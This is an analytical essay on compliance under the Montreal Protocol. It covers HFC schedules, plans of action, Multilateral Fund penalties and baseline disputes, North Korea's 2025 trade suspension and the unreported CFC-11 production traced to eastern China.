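Kazakhstan shows how long a state can remain under review. In 2000 the Committee was asking it to explain why it had departed from its reduction schedule for the older chemicals. In 2017 the parties accepted a revised plan of action for HCFCs that runs to 2030. The plan set Kazakhstan's 2025 limit at zero, except for the restricted uses that the treaty allows developed countries until 2030.

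In July 2026 the Committee could not tell whether Kazakhstan had kept to this limit because the country had not yet reported its 2025 data, according to UNEP's report on the meeting. Parties have until 30 September to report, so Kazakhstan was not late, and only 113 parties had reported by the meeting. The Committee asked for the figures by 15 September so that it could examine them at its next meeting.

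Kazakhstan has kept its role in the treaty while under a plan. In 2026 it sits on the Multilateral Fund's Executive Committee, although it cannot receive money from the Fund.

### A separate schedule for HFCs

The governments that asked for extra time in 1995 got no formal extension. But Article 2J of the Protocol, which the parties added in Kigali in 2016 to cut HFCs, gives Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan a slower start than other parties outside Article 5.

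| | Most developed countries | The five states |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Average HFC consumption in 2011–13, plus 15% of the HCFC baseline | The same average, plus 25% of the HCFC baseline |
| First cut | 10% from 2019 | 5% from 2020 |
| Second cut | 40% from 2024 | 35% from 2025 |
| Later cuts | 70% from 2029, 80% from 2034, 85% from 2036 | The same |

The larger HCFC share matters as much as the dates. Suppose a country's average HFC consumption and its HCFC baseline were both 100, measured in tonnes of CO2-equivalent. Its HFC limits for 2026 would be:

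Ordinary schedule: (100 + 15) × 0.60 = 69

Separate schedule: (100 + 25) × 0.65 = 81.25

The separate schedule would allow this country about 18% more. The advantage shrinks after 2029, when the percentages become the same and only the baselines differ.

Azerbaijan is not one of the five but wants the same separate schedule. The Kigali Amendment took effect for it on 22 February 2026, two years after the 40% cut began for most developed countries. It had joined the Protocol itself thirty years earlier, after the CFC deadline had passed. The Ozone Secretariat's *Draft decisions for consideration by the Thirty-Eighth Meeting of the Parties* (2026) includes Azerbaijan's proposal that the parties confirm the separate schedule applies to it. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that Azerbaijan raised practical problems, such as establishing its baseline, when it presented the idea in July 2026.

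### Tajikistan: 22 months to a decision

Tajikistan exceeded its limit even on the slower schedule. It consumed 457,613 tonnes of CO2-equivalent in 2023 against a limit of 424,270, an excess of about 8%. The case then moved as follows:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2023 | The year of the excess ends |
| October 2024 | Tajikistan reports its data, just after the 30 September deadline |
| 25 July 2025 | The Secretariat asks for an explanation |
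| 7 November 2025 | The parties declare Tajikistan in non-compliance |
| 31 March 2026 | Tajikistan's plan of action is due, but it does not send one |
| July 2026 | The Committee urges it to send a plan by 15 September |

The Secretariat wrote to Tajikistan nine months after the report, which was the longest delay it might have shortened. An earlier letter would have let the Committee take up the case in July 2025, and the Committee could then have pressed for a plan months before the parties met. The declaration would not have come any sooner, because Tajikistan's three months to reply would have run past the parties' 2024 meeting.

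The delay was costly because the limit was about to fall. Tajikistan's limit for 2023 was 95% of its baseline, which puts the baseline at 446,600 tonnes. The limit for 2024 was the same, and Tajikistan exceeded it again, with 456,901 tonnes. From 2025 the limit is 65% of the baseline:

446,600 × 0.65 = 290,290 tonnes

Tajikistan had to cut its HFC consumption by 36% from its 2024 level within a year to meet its 2025 limit. Because the limit fell, a government that was 8% over in 2023 could be more than 50% over in 2025 without using any more HFCs.

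The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/15* contains the usual offer of assistance and the usual caution. Like Kazakhstan, Tajikistan cannot get that assistance from the Multilateral Fund. When Tajikistan missed the deadline for its plan, the Committee repeated the request and did not recommend a penalty.

The parties issued the caution after 2024 had ended, so Tajikistan's repeated excess that year is not evidence of whether the caution works. Less than two months of 2025 remained by then, which makes 2026 the first full year in which the caution could influence Tajikistan's imports. The data for 2026 are not due until 30 September 2027.

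## Plans of action and benchmarks for developing countries

For most of the treaty's first decade, developing countries had no tonnage limit. They had to report data and stay under the cap of 0.3 kilograms per head, which few exceeded. The freeze on CFCs took effect on 1 July 1999 and required each country to keep its consumption at or below its 1995–97 average. Within a few years, developing countries made up most of the Implementation Committee's cases.

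A freeze at a past average can require a country to cut its use. A country that used 80 tonnes in 1995, 100 in 1996 and 120 in 1997 would have a baseline of 100 tonnes. If it still used 120 in 1999, it would be 20% over its limit without any growth since 1997. Many governments had also estimated their baselines from poor records. In 2001 the parties told governments to take requests for baseline changes to the Committee, and in 2003 they set out the evidence a government must supply.

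HFCs have raised the same problems again. Most developing countries had to freeze their HFC consumption in 2024, at a baseline that combines their average for 2020–22 with a share of their HCFC baseline. Covid-19 disrupted trade in those years, and several governments have said their baselines came out too low.

### What the standard decision contains

When a government admits exceeding its limit and offers a schedule for ending the excess, the parties write the schedule into a decision. The form of these decisions has changed little since the 1998 decisions on Russia's neighbours. The draft decision on Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, which the Committee sent to the parties in July 2026, is typical. Its amounts are in tonnes of CO2-equivalent.

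| Part | What the draft contains |
|---|---|
| Background | Dates of ratification, and the $2,124,493 that the Multilateral Fund has approved for the country |
| Finding | Consumption of 45,975 tonnes in 2024 exceeded the limit of 25,280, so the country was in non-compliance |
| Benchmarks | No more than 36,002 tonnes in 2026, and the treaty limit from 2027 |
| Promised policies | Stronger licensing and quota rules by 2027, compulsory training for technicians, a ban or gradual limit on equipment that uses the most warming HFCs, a market study, and publicity |
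| Monitoring and help | The parties watch progress closely and continue assistance while the country meets its commitments |
| Caution | If it fails to return to compliance, the parties will consider item C, such as stopping its supply of HFCs |

The benchmarks act as a temporary limit. The Committee cannot waive the treaty limit, so a country that uses 36,002 tonnes in 2026 is still in breach. But if a country has a plan, the Committee checks its use against that plan, and the country stays in good standing as long as it keeps to it. The parties treated Russia in much the same way in the 1990s, when they refused it a grace period and then let it follow its own timetable.

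In the early 2000s, countries usually promised an import licensing system with quotas and a ban on equipment that needed CFCs. The quota is the most important of the promised policies. A country that makes no HFCs can consume only what it imports, so its government can control nearly all consumption by dividing the country's limit among importers and refusing further permits.

Saint Vincent's other promises are weaker, and only the licensing rules have a date. The government plans to carry out the remaining four through its national HFC plan, which the Multilateral Fund had not yet approved when the Committee endorsed the draft. The draft also records the commitments "without prejudice to the operation of the financial mechanism", so the parties' acceptance of the schedule does not oblige the Fund to pay for it.

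### Saint Vincent's two timetables

Saint Vincent reported its 2024 consumption on 5 February 2025, and the Secretariat asked for an explanation on 25 July. The government cited the pandemic, the 2021 eruption of the La Soufrière volcano, and the rebuilding and hotel construction that followed. It offered to return to compliance in 2034, with some supporting policies running to 2035. It argued that by then most of the country's HFC equipment would have worn out and owners would have recovered their investment.

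According to UNEP's report on the 2025 meeting, many Committee members thought this too long, and one proposed 2029. The limit falls to 90% of the baseline that year:

25,280 × 0.90 = 22,752 tonnes

The 2034 plan would therefore have required Saint Vincent to cut its consumption to half the 2024 level, but only after about ten years in breach. In November 2025 the parties asked for a new plan and issued the usual caution. In June 2026 the government proposed returning to compliance in 2027.

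The change of date looks like a success for pressure, but the yearly figures are harder to interpret:

| Year | Consumption (tonnes of CO2-equivalent) | Compared with the limit of 25,280 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 45,975 | 82% over |
| 2025 | 17,599 | 30% under |
| 2026 | 36,002 allowed by the plan | 42% over |
| 2027 | At or below the limit | Compliant |

Saint Vincent had restricted imports in January 2025, before the Secretariat wrote to it and ten months before the caution, so neither the procedure nor a threat can explain the cut. While its government was asking for nine more years, the country was on course to finish 2025 well within its limit. The restrictions left too little gas for repairing existing equipment, so in January 2026, two months after the caution, the government raised the quota and planned to breach its limit again.

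The planned excess looks smaller if 2025 and 2026 are counted together. Consumption over the two years would be 53,601 tonnes, 6% above the combined limit of 50,560. An importer that buys little one year often has to buy more the next. The treaty does not let countries carry unused allowances forward, but in the 1990s the parties took no action against the Czech Republic when its methyl bromide imports averaged below the limit over two years.

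On balance, the case favours the managerial view of the breach, since the country was a small tourist economy rebuilding after a disaster. It also gives some support to the escalation view, because the government shortened its timetable by seven years after the parties refused its first offer. However, UNEP staff helped write the second plan, so the refusal may not fully explain the change.

### What the Fund can withhold

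For a developing country, losing a grant is a more immediate risk than losing trade. A government with an approved phase-out plan signs an agreement with the Fund's Executive Committee that sets a maximum consumption for each year and divides the grant into instalments, called tranches. To receive the next tranche, the government has to show that it met its targets and report how it spent the last one. If it missed a target, it is no longer entitled to payment on the agreed date. The Committee can set a new date, and it can also deduct a fixed sum for every kilogram above the target.

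Suppose an agreement allows 10 ODP tonnes, the country uses 11, and the deduction is $180 per kilogram:

1,000 kg × $180 = $180,000

If a country faced a hypothetical deduction of $180,000 and its next tranche were worth $150,000, it would lose the whole tranche but not the other $30,000, because recent agreements cap the deduction at the tranche the country is requesting. Up to that cap, the deduction grows with the excess, unlike suspension of trade, which the parties either impose or do not. The deduction gives the Fund the kind of intermediate penalty that Ayres and Braithwaite thought regulators needed.

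The Fund also pays for outside checks. Typically an independent expert interviews customs officers, importers and the national ozone office, then reports on whether the licensing system works. Routine checks take six to nine months. These experts are the closest thing the treaty has to inspectors, and they carry out checks when a payment depends on the result.

Funding agreements can require more than the treaty does. UNEP's report on the July 2026 meeting shows that the HCFC plans approved by then would eliminate 85.6% of developing countries' baseline consumption, while the treaty required a cut of 67.5%. A country can therefore comply with the treaty and still miss a target that affects its grant.

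This system has a gap at the start of each new phase-out, because the Fund has no tranche to withhold until it approves a country's plan. Saint Vincent had money to prepare its HFC plan, but the plan, due in mid-2026, slipped to December. By October 2026 the Fund had approved first-stage HFC plans for 91 countries, worth $174.5 million in total (Ozone Secretariat, *The Kigali Amendment*, 2026), or about $1.9 million each on average.

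The Fund and the Committee also still share less information than they could. In 2025 a Committee member said that a country's difficulties often show up first in its reports to the Fund or its agencies, and wondered whether someone could alert the Committee earlier. Victor noticed a similar problem in the 1990s.

### Mali and the baseline

A country that exceeds its limit can cut consumption or show that the limit is wrong. Mali argued that its limit was wrong after reporting consumption of 1,773,126 tonnes of CO2-equivalent in 2024, more than four times the limit of 399,935. In October 2025 its government said that it had regarded its baseline figures as provisional, although it had never told the Secretariat so. It had not required permits for HFC imports during the baseline years, and it had submitted its figures without a survey because it could not afford one.

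The parties gave Mali a choice in November 2025 between documenting a higher baseline and submitting a plan of action. Mali asked for an increase of 273.5%:

399,935 × 3.735 = 1,493,757 tonnes

Even this baseline would leave Mali's 2024 consumption 19% over its limit, so it would still need a plan. But the revision would be worth far more than one year's relief, because every later limit is a percentage of the baseline:

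| From | Share of baseline allowed | Limit now (tonnes) | Limit if the parties agree (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100% | 400,000 | 1,494,000 |
| 2029 | 90% | 360,000 | 1,344,000 |
| 2035 | 70% | 280,000 | 1,046,000 |
| 2040 | 50% | 200,000 | 747,000 |
| 2045 | 20% | 80,000 | 299,000 |

Mali's new figures came from a survey that UNEP had helped to finance. Experts extrapolated from it to parts of the market it had not covered and compared the result with what importers told them. Mali's only supporting documents were signed declarations from importers. It said invoices and customs papers were unavailable because of the conflict in the country since 2012. In July 2026 members sympathised but did not approve the request. They asked for better evidence by 15 September, including shipping documents from Mali's trading partners.

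Exporters' records are a sensible source of data on Mali's imports, because foreign governments have no obvious reason to inflate the figures. Governments named the destination of 99% of the exports they reported for 2024. Such records can still be incomplete. Morocco's first HFC baseline was based partly on exporters' figures, and in 2025 the parties raised it by 42% after Morocco produced invoices.

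The Committee requires sufficient evidence even when a country's explanation is plausible. Since 2024, Armenia has asked for its baseline to be raised by 56%, and the Committee has found its evidence insufficient at five meetings in a row. Armenia's representative estimated that 90% of purchases were made through two online marketplaces in Russia, which belongs to the same customs union, so Armenian customs did not record them. One marketplace could supply only partial figures and the other supplied none. The independent expert who checks Armenia's HFC consumption for the Fund will also examine the baseline years, with results expected in 2027.

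Guinea had lost customs records in a fire, but its importers had reported the number, contents and weight of the cylinders they bought. The Secretariat added these up and got the same total as the government, so the Committee approved Guinea's request. Some members asked why Guinea should fare better than Armenia, and the answer was that Guinea's figures could be checked.

Some revisions tighten a limit. Belize asked to lower its baseline by 67% after finding that officials had used the wrong unit conversions. Its figure for 2021 fell from 1,137,903 tonnes to 112,035. Brazil asked to reduce its recorded consumption for 2022 by 12%, which it attributed to export licences that companies had not used within the 180 days allowed. Both governments gave up allowed consumption they could have kept, which is good evidence that many corrections are honest. This does not help in judging Mali's revision,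 because Mali stands to gain from the change.

### Libya: ten years to close a file

In 2015 the parties accepted a plan from Libya, which had exceeded its HCFC limits. Libya promised to stop public bodies from buying air conditioners that contained HCFCs, and to consider banning imports of them. It banned the imports in March 2025. That year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's list of recommendations, the Committee congratulated Libya on returning to compliance but asked how much old equipment was still in stock and how many ministries were following the purchasing rule.

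Libya replied that HCFC units made up only 0.4% of the relevant imports through the port of Misurata, and that alternatives were cheaper and dominated sales. Ministries bought from the lowest bidder, so they already tended to choose the alternatives. In November 2025 the parties adopted a decision on Libya's adherence to its plan.

Supporters of the managerial view can point out that the Committee kept asking questions for ten years, through a period of civil war, without resorting to a penalty. But by the time the bans took effect, Libyans were already buying little of what they prohibited. The plan probably did more to keep the government in touch with the Committee than to change what Libyans bought.

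### The record as a whole

UNEP's July 2026 report accounts for sixteen parties whose figures had put them over a limit in 2024:

| Position by July 2026 | Parties |
|---|---|
| Within the limit after correcting its data | Eritrea, Mozambique, Namibia, Sri Lanka, Uganda, Zambia |
| Within the limit after a new baseline | Bosnia and Herzegovina, Morocco |
| Unsettled | Cabo Verde, Guinea, Mali, Saint Lucia |
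| Over the limit, with a plan of action | Israel, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines |
| Over the limit, without a current plan | North Korea, Tajikistan |

Half of the apparent breaches were resolved when governments checked their figures. Cabo Verde had not answered the Secretariat's letters. Guinea had a new baseline and was within its limit in 2025, but still had to provide an explanation for 2024. The Committee had postponed Saint Lucia's case under a special arrangement for countries whose baselines the pandemic had distorted.

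The managerial view predicts that poorer parties will break their limits at a higher rate. About 147 parties are developing countries under the treaty and 51 are not. Fourteen of the 147 (9.5%) appeared on the list, compared with two of the 51 (3.9%). Without the eight parties that cleared themselves, the rates are almost equal, at 4.1% and 3.9%. Lack of capacity is more evident in parties' paperwork than in their consumption. The numbers are small, however, and the two parties outside the developing group are Israel, the only rich country in the table, and Tajikistan, which is poor.

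Plans of action are now fairly rare, and in October 2025 the Committee was following just three. Libya had completed its plan and Kazakhstan had kept to its limit for 2024. North Korea had missed its targets in three years out of five, and said it had never received the aid its plan depended on. These results fit the managerial view, but three cases are too few to settle much, and Kazakhstan kept to its plan without any right to money from the Fund.

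Developing countries as a group have done better than the individual cases suggest. In 2024 they consumed 35.9% of their HCFC baseline, when the treaty allowed them 65%. They were so far below the limit that it can't have been what held most of them back. The Fund's deeper targets are one likely reason, and cheap substitutes of the kind Libya described are another. Downs and colleagues would count the cheap substitutes as evidence that the treaty had become easy to comply with. In 2025 the limit fell to 32.5%, which required the group to cut its consumption by about another 9% in one year, and the Fund's staff expected it to succeed. The group total can hide small countries that are over their own limits.

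The Ozone Secretariat's briefing note reports that almost all parties have met their first HFC targets. For most developing countries that target was only a freeze, and they do not have to make their first cut until 2029.

This evidence does not separate the effect of the help from the effect of the threat behind it. Developing countries receive their phase-out grants under agreements that let the Fund withhold payment, so there is no comparison group that received the money unconditionally. Trade penalties give the enforcement view little support, since the parties had not suspended anyone's trade when these countries made their cuts. The Fund's deductions support it more, if the prospect of losing a tranche counts as a penalty. The escalation view fits the system's design best, but that fit does not show that each step was needed.

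### Less money from 2027

The parties met in Kigali from 2 to 7 November 2026. In its account of the main outcomes, the Ozone Secretariat reported 22 decisions but did not single out Saint Vincent or Mali. The parties had a draft decision on Saint Vincent to consider and probably adopted it, since they had adopted all nine of the Committee's drafts the year before. In July there was no draft decision on Mali, only the request for more documents. The parties also failed to agree on proposals to improve licensing systems and data reporting, the weaknesses behind Mali's case, and will take up the proposals again in 2027.

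The parties spent much of the week on funding. They agreed on $695 million for the Fund for 2027–2029, with $360 million in new money and $335 million carried over from earlier contributions. The treaty's technical panel had estimated the need at $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion, slightly less than its earlier estimate, allAfrica reported. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had recommended an amount similar to the $965 million for 2024–2026, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

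The agreed sum is 28% below the previous round and 57% of the panel's lowest estimate. The Secretariat still called the support adequate. The United States and Australia argued in July that the last round had exceeded what developing countries needed, and the carried-over money is some evidence for this. But slow spending can also mean that countries are late in preparing projects, as Saint Vincent was, and will need the money later.

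The new funding period ends in 2029, the year of the first HFC cut for most developing countries. If the panel's estimate is right, some of them will reach that date without the equipment or training they had counted on. They could then use their right under Article 5 to notify the Secretariat that they cannot comply, which would delay the non-compliance procedure. Donors that give less in 2027 may therefore find it harder to caution these countries in 2030.

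## North Korea and the first suspension of trade

North Korea is the only party with which the others have suspended trade. Most developing countries will get less money from the Multilateral Fund after 2026, but North Korea already gets none, because UN Security Council sanctions stopped its projects.

In 2019 North Korea exceeded its limits for both producing and consuming HCFCs. In October 2020 it submitted a plan of action to return to compliance by 2023, which the parties accepted in 2020 in decision XXXII/6. They also cautioned North Korea in that decision, so it received its first warning before it had missed any of the plan's benchmarks.

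### A plan that depended on aid

By its own figures, North Korea makes some of its HCFCs and imports the rest. Consumption minus production gives its net imports, which shows what the plan would have changed (in ODP tonnes):

2021: 58.00 − 24.80 = 33.20

2023: 33.20 − 0 = 33.20

North Korea would have stopped producing HCFCs and kept importing as much as before. Ending production would have gone further than the treaty, which still allowed the country to produce 17.9 ODP tonnes in 2023.

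According to UNEP's report on the Committee's meeting of autumn 2025, the government said when it submitted the plan that carrying it out would depend on technical and financial help from the Fund. Its representative later told the Committee that meeting the 2021 targets depended on finishing work the Fund was supposed to support. The Committee's president repeated the condition to the Meeting of the Parties. The parties therefore knew when they accepted the plan that it relied on outside money. They also had reason to doubt that the money would come, because the Security Council had adopted its broadest sanctions on North Korea in 2016 and 2017.

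North Korea kept to the plan in 2020 and 2022. In the other three years it reported these figures:

| Year | Production (ODP tonnes) | Production limit | Consumption (ODP tonnes) | Consumption limit | Net imports (consumption minus production) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 24.81 | 24.80 | 58.03 | 58.00 | 33.22 |
| 2023 | 24.77 | 0 | 57.76 | 33.20 | 32.99 |
| 2024 | 21.61 | 17.9 | 51.43 | 50.7 | 29.82 |

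The limits for 2021 and 2023 come from the plan, and those for 2024 come from the treaty itself. The excess in 2021 was trivial. If it was all HCFC-22, North Korea used about half a tonne too much, out of roughly a thousand tonnes that year. The breach in 2023 was serious, because production was supposed to end but had hardly changed. In 2024 production fell by 13% but was still 21% over the limit, while consumption was only 1.4% over.

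### Three cautions and a deadline

The Committee repeatedly asked North Korea about the 2021 figures. In March 2024, two North Korean representatives told the Secretariat in person that the excess was a calculation error. North Korea could have corrected the figure by sending a request with an explanatory note, but it never did. The parties cautioned it a second time in 2023 and a third time in 2024, when they also complained about its lack of response.

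A North Korean representative told the Committee's first meeting of 2025 that his government had partly banned HCFC imports and run publicity campaigns, but had received none of the technology or money it considered the basic condition for the plan. The Committee replied that it would recommend measures under item C of the indicative list unless North Korea sent the requested explanations and revised plan, but North Korea sent nothing more.

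That autumn, several members said North Korea had already received enough requests and cautions. The Committee drafted a decision, which the parties adopted as decision XXXVII/12 on 7 November 2025, the last day of their meeting, along with the Committee's eight other drafts (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025). North Korea did not attend. Sollberger and colleagues quoted a delegate who called the decision a "clear escalation" towards "hard sanctions".

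The draft would suspend all parties' rights to trade in HCFCs with North Korea, so that "no such trade will be permissible under the Protocol". The stated purpose is "to assist" North Korea in returning to compliance. The suspension would last until the Committee judges from North Korea's annual data that the country is back within its HCFC limits, or until the parties decide otherwise.

The standard caution gave the example of cutting off a country's supply. The suspension goes further by also stopping other parties from buying HCFCs from North Korea. It applies only to HCFCs, and it does not cover air conditioners already filled with them because the treaty does not count chemicals inside finished goods.

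North Korea was the first country to have its trade suspended because its breach had lasted so long and it had failed to respond, more than because of the breach's size. At the same meeting, the parties gave Mali a choice of next steps without even a caution, although its HFC consumption was more than four times its limit. Mali's breach was new, and it had answered the Secretariat's letter. North Korea had been in breach for most of six years and had stopped replying.

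### North Korea's defence

North Korea replied in a diplomatic note in December 2025. According to UNEP's report on the Committee's July 2026 meeting, North Korea called the suspension wholly unacceptable and repeated that the promised cuts had depended on equipment and technology that never arrived. It also said it expected no cooperation but would continue to carry out its obligations.

The Secretariat then tried several times to contact the government and got no response. In July 2026, while the parties' working group was meeting in Bangkok, it finally spoke to a staff member from North Korea's mission to Thailand. He said that his country could not return to compliance because the Security Council's sanctions had blocked the help it was due as a developing country. The Secretariat answered that it had no power over the sanctions but was willing to work on a new plan that took them into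 account. An official told the Committee that the situation had no precedent.

UNEP and the UN Industrial Development Organization, the two agencies that had worked in North Korea, confirmed that sanctions had ended all their earlier work there on HCFCs and on supporting the national ozone office. The agencies also could not pay for travel, so North Korea did not attend regional meetings held outside Bangkok.

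But UNEP also said that it could offer information or a place at a regional meeting despite the sanctions, and that North Korea had never asked. Sanctions do not explain why the government left the 2021 figure uncorrected, since an explanatory note costs nothing. They are a much better excuse for failing to end production, since doing so in Russia cost 26.2 million dollars, most of it from abroad. Even this excuse is incomplete, because the Security Council imposed the sanctions in response to North Korea's own nuclear and missile programmes.

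North Korea could also have made this argument formally, by giving notice under Article 5 that promised help had fallen short. This would have suspended the non-compliance procedure until the parties considered the notice. Neither of UNEP's reports records such a notice. A notice would probably not have brought in any money, because obligations under the UN Charter override those of other treaties, so donors could not have ignored the sanctions. But it would have forced the parties to discuss the missing aid before a penalty.

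### Trying to restore contact

In July 2026 the Committee accepted that North Korea had explained why it exceeded the limits. North Korea's reasons were largely the ones its representative had given a year earlier, before the parties suspended its trade partly on the grounds that it had not explained itself.

Eight months after the parties imposed the penalty, the Committee urged North Korea to set up a reliable channel of communication with the Secretariat. If there was none within 60 days, the Secretariat was to look for another route, possibly through a third party. One member had suggested asking a country with better relations with North Korea to mediate. The Committee also asked the Secretariat to look into an online workshop with North Korean officials, and to summarise the sanctions, including what help they allowed and how they might affect a new plan.

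A new plan for returning to compliance would not by itself end North Korea's suspension, although other countries in breach stay in good standing while they follow their plans. North Korea must first show compliance in its data, unless the parties vote or agree to lift the suspension earlier. It therefore has little reason to work on a plan. The parties could change this by offering to restore trade when it meets an early benchmark.

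In July the Committee drafted no decision on North Korea for the November 2026 meeting in Kigali. The Ozone Secretariat's account of that meeting's main outcomes covers funding, HFC-23 emissions and the running of the treaty, and reports no change to the suspension.

### What the suspension costs

At first sight, the penalty does North Korea almost no harm. The Secretariat told the Committee that no party had reported exporting HCFCs to North Korea after 2021. A few had reported buying small amounts from it in 2025, and those sales are the only reported trade that the suspension would have stopped.

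North Korea's own figures, however, imply net imports of 33 ODP tonnes in 2023 and 30 in 2024. The 2024 imports were 58% of its consumption that year and would weigh about 540 tonnes if they were all HCFC-22. Either someone sold it these chemicals or the figures are wrong. UNEP's reports record no discussion of the mismatch.

If North Korea's figures are right, its suppliers were smuggling, leaving the sales out of their governments' reports, or naming another destination. A ban on lawful trade will not deter such sellers much. If other governments stopped them, North Korea's consumption would fall to what it makes itself, 21.61 ODP tonnes at the 2024 rate. That would put it within its consumption limit, which halved to about 25 ODP tonnes in 2025. Its production would still be more than twice the new production limit of about 9 ODP tonnes, so the suspension would continue. The government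 would also have a reason to make more HCFCs at home to replace the lost imports, which the suspension cannot prevent.

If the exporters' reports are right and North Korea imported nothing, its consumption in 2024 was about 21.6 ODP tonnes, far below the limit of 50.7, and only its production broke the rules. The suspension would then not stop any existing trade. North Korea may also be estimating its figures. Its reported production in 2021 was within 0.01 ODP tonnes of the planned amount, and the figure for 2023 was almost the same.

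In either case the suspension puts little pressure on North Korea. It also costs other countries very little, which probably helped it pass without debate. Cutting off a country that bought HCFCs openly from several suppliers would have cost them sales.

### Did the parties have the power to do it?

Item C makes any suspension subject to the general law of treaties, including Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires a material breach and unanimity. In its draft, the Committee cited item C but did not mention Article 60 or call the breach material.

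The breach would probably qualify, because the limits on production and consumption are the core of the treaty and North Korea exceeded the production limit by 38% in 2023. A 1.4% excess in consumption alone would have been a weak basis.

Whether the parties agreed unanimously is less certain, because consensus means only that nobody in the room objected, and a government that did not attend has not obviously agreed. Unanimity may not be needed if the non-compliance procedure counts as the treaty's own rule on breaches, but then it is hard to see why item C refers to the general rules.

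The law of treaties also expects a state to give notice, normally of at least three months, before it suspends a treaty. The Committee recommended the suspension on 1 November 2025, and the parties adopted it six days later. The three cautions issued over five years are a reasonable substitute for notice that supplies to North Korea would be cut, but they did not mention sales by North Korea. North Korea has called the decision unacceptable, but UNEP's account does not record a legal challenge. Without one, these questions are likely to stay open.

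The parties had restricted a member's trade before, when their 1995 decision put conditions on Russia's exports. Russia was one of the world's largest CFC exporters, so that measure may have mattered more commercially than the suspension of North Korea's HCFC trade. But the parties never called it a suspension, and they recommended aid in the same decision. With North Korea, they cited item C, stopped both imports and exports, and offered no money. The North Korean case was the first in which the parties openly used their power to suspend trade, and a later Meeting can now cite it.

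### How the three views read the case

The managerial approach explains the production figures well. North Korea said from the start that it needed help to stop making HCFCs, the help did not come, and production continued. It also reported excesses that it could easily have hidden, including one of 0.01 ODP tonnes. But the approach does not explain North Korea's silence well, because a government that wanted to comply should have accepted free advice and answered letters.

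A supporter of enforcement would point to the five years between the first caution and the suspension, when North Korea could see that each caution led only to another. The penalty was also small, because sanctions had already cut the country off from most trade. On this reading, the suspension matters mainly because it shows other governments that the parties will carry out the threat in their standard caution.

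The order of events fits the escalation approach better here than in any other case, moving from a plan to requests, cautions, a specific threat and then a penalty. But North Korea did not get the help that Ayres and Braithwaite put at the bottom of their pyramid. The Fund had no grant to withhold, whereas in the 1990s Mauritania sent its missing data within days when it stood to lose its funding. Under the escalation approach, a country short of money should stall if it faces a penalty without help, and North Korea has stalled so far.

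North Korea's 2025 data, due by 30 September 2026, will show little about the penalty's effect, because the suspension covered only the last eight weeks of that year. The 2026 data are due a year later. A drop in production to about 9 ODP tonnes without aid would favour the enforcement approach, unless the plant had broken down. If production stays near 20 tonnes, that is the result expected under both the managerial and escalation approaches.

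Testing whether help alone would end North Korea's production would require the Security Council to let equipment in. If the parties then lifted the trade suspension in exchange for a plan and North Korea still ended production, help would have been enough. If it took the equipment but kept producing until the parties threatened to suspend its trade again, the threat would have mattered too. The import figures are a separate check on whether the ban is working. If North Korea still reports net imports of about 30 ODP tonnes for 2026, somebody is still selling to it.

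## Production that nobody reported

The parties suspended North Korea's HCFC trade because of figures that North Korea had sent them. If it had reported ending production in 2023, as its plan required, the Committee might have had few questions. During the 2010s, factories elsewhere made a banned chemical in far larger amounts. No government reported this production, and scientists discovered it by measuring the chemical in the air.

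### The slowdown in CFC-11's decline

CFC-11 was used mainly in insulating foam. The treaty required every country to stop making it by 2010, and governments had reported almost no production since 2006. Old foam still leaks the gas, so emissions could not fall to zero, but they should have kept shrinking. Sunlight in the upper atmosphere slowly destroys CFC-11, so its concentration falls when emissions are smaller than the losses.

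Stephen Montzka, a chemist at the US government's atmospheric research agency, and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018) that the concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere fell steadily from 2002 to 2012, then only about half as fast. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes (plus or minus 5,000), or about 25%. Changes in the circulation of the upper atmosphere could explain up to half of that rise.

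Two other measurements suggested a new source in eastern Asia. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50%, so the extra gas was coming from the north. On Mauna Loa, a mountain in Hawaii, air with more CFC-11 also began to contain more of other industrial chemicals. The team thought that leaks from old products could not explain the increase and that somebody was probably making CFC-11 again.

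### Tracing the gas to eastern China

Remote stations are good for measuring global totals because the air that reaches them is well mixed. To locate a source, scientists need a station close enough to record the plumes before they disperse. They measure the gas many times a day and use weather data to trace where the air has been.

Suppose that on Monday the wind crosses provinces A and B before reaching the station, and the reading is 12 units above normal. On Tuesday it crosses only B, and the reading is 2 above normal. If the wind passed over B in the same way on both days, A added about 10 units. With thousands of readings, a computer can search for the map of emissions that best matches them all. Errors in the wind data affect the result, and so do the researchers' starting assumptions about where the emissions are. Places whose air seldom reaches the station hardly appear on the map.

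*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019) estimated that eastern China emitted 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, give or take 3,000 tonnes. Matthew Rigby, an atmospheric chemist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues based the estimate on measurements from stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. Most of the increase came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Eastern China's increase accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global rise. The team could not tell where the rest came from because too few stations record plumes from other industrial regions.

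Foam holds most of its gas for decades, so the factories must have made much more CFC-11 than escaped. The treaty's 2022 scientific assessment estimated unreported production in 2012–2019 at 320,000 to 700,000 tonnes. If only 40% of the lowest figure came from eastern China, production there would have averaged 16,000 ODP tonnes a year, roughly 275 times the HCFC consumption North Korea reported for 2021.

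### Raids, prosecutions and a fall in emissions

Air measurements could point to a province but not to a company. In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, published evidence about individual companies in *Blowing It*, a report based on its investigators' contacts with Chinese foam makers. Eighteen companies in ten provinces told the investigators that they used CFC-11. Several preferred it to the legal alternatives because it was cheaper and made better foam.

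China's government ordered nationwide inspections that summer. It closed illegal plants, prosecuted companies and began to expand its monitoring. In 2020 a court in Zhejiang province jailed the head of a foam company for ten months for buying CFC-11, and fined the company. Inspectors found much smaller amounts than the air measurements implied, so they probably missed most of the production or arrived after it had stopped.

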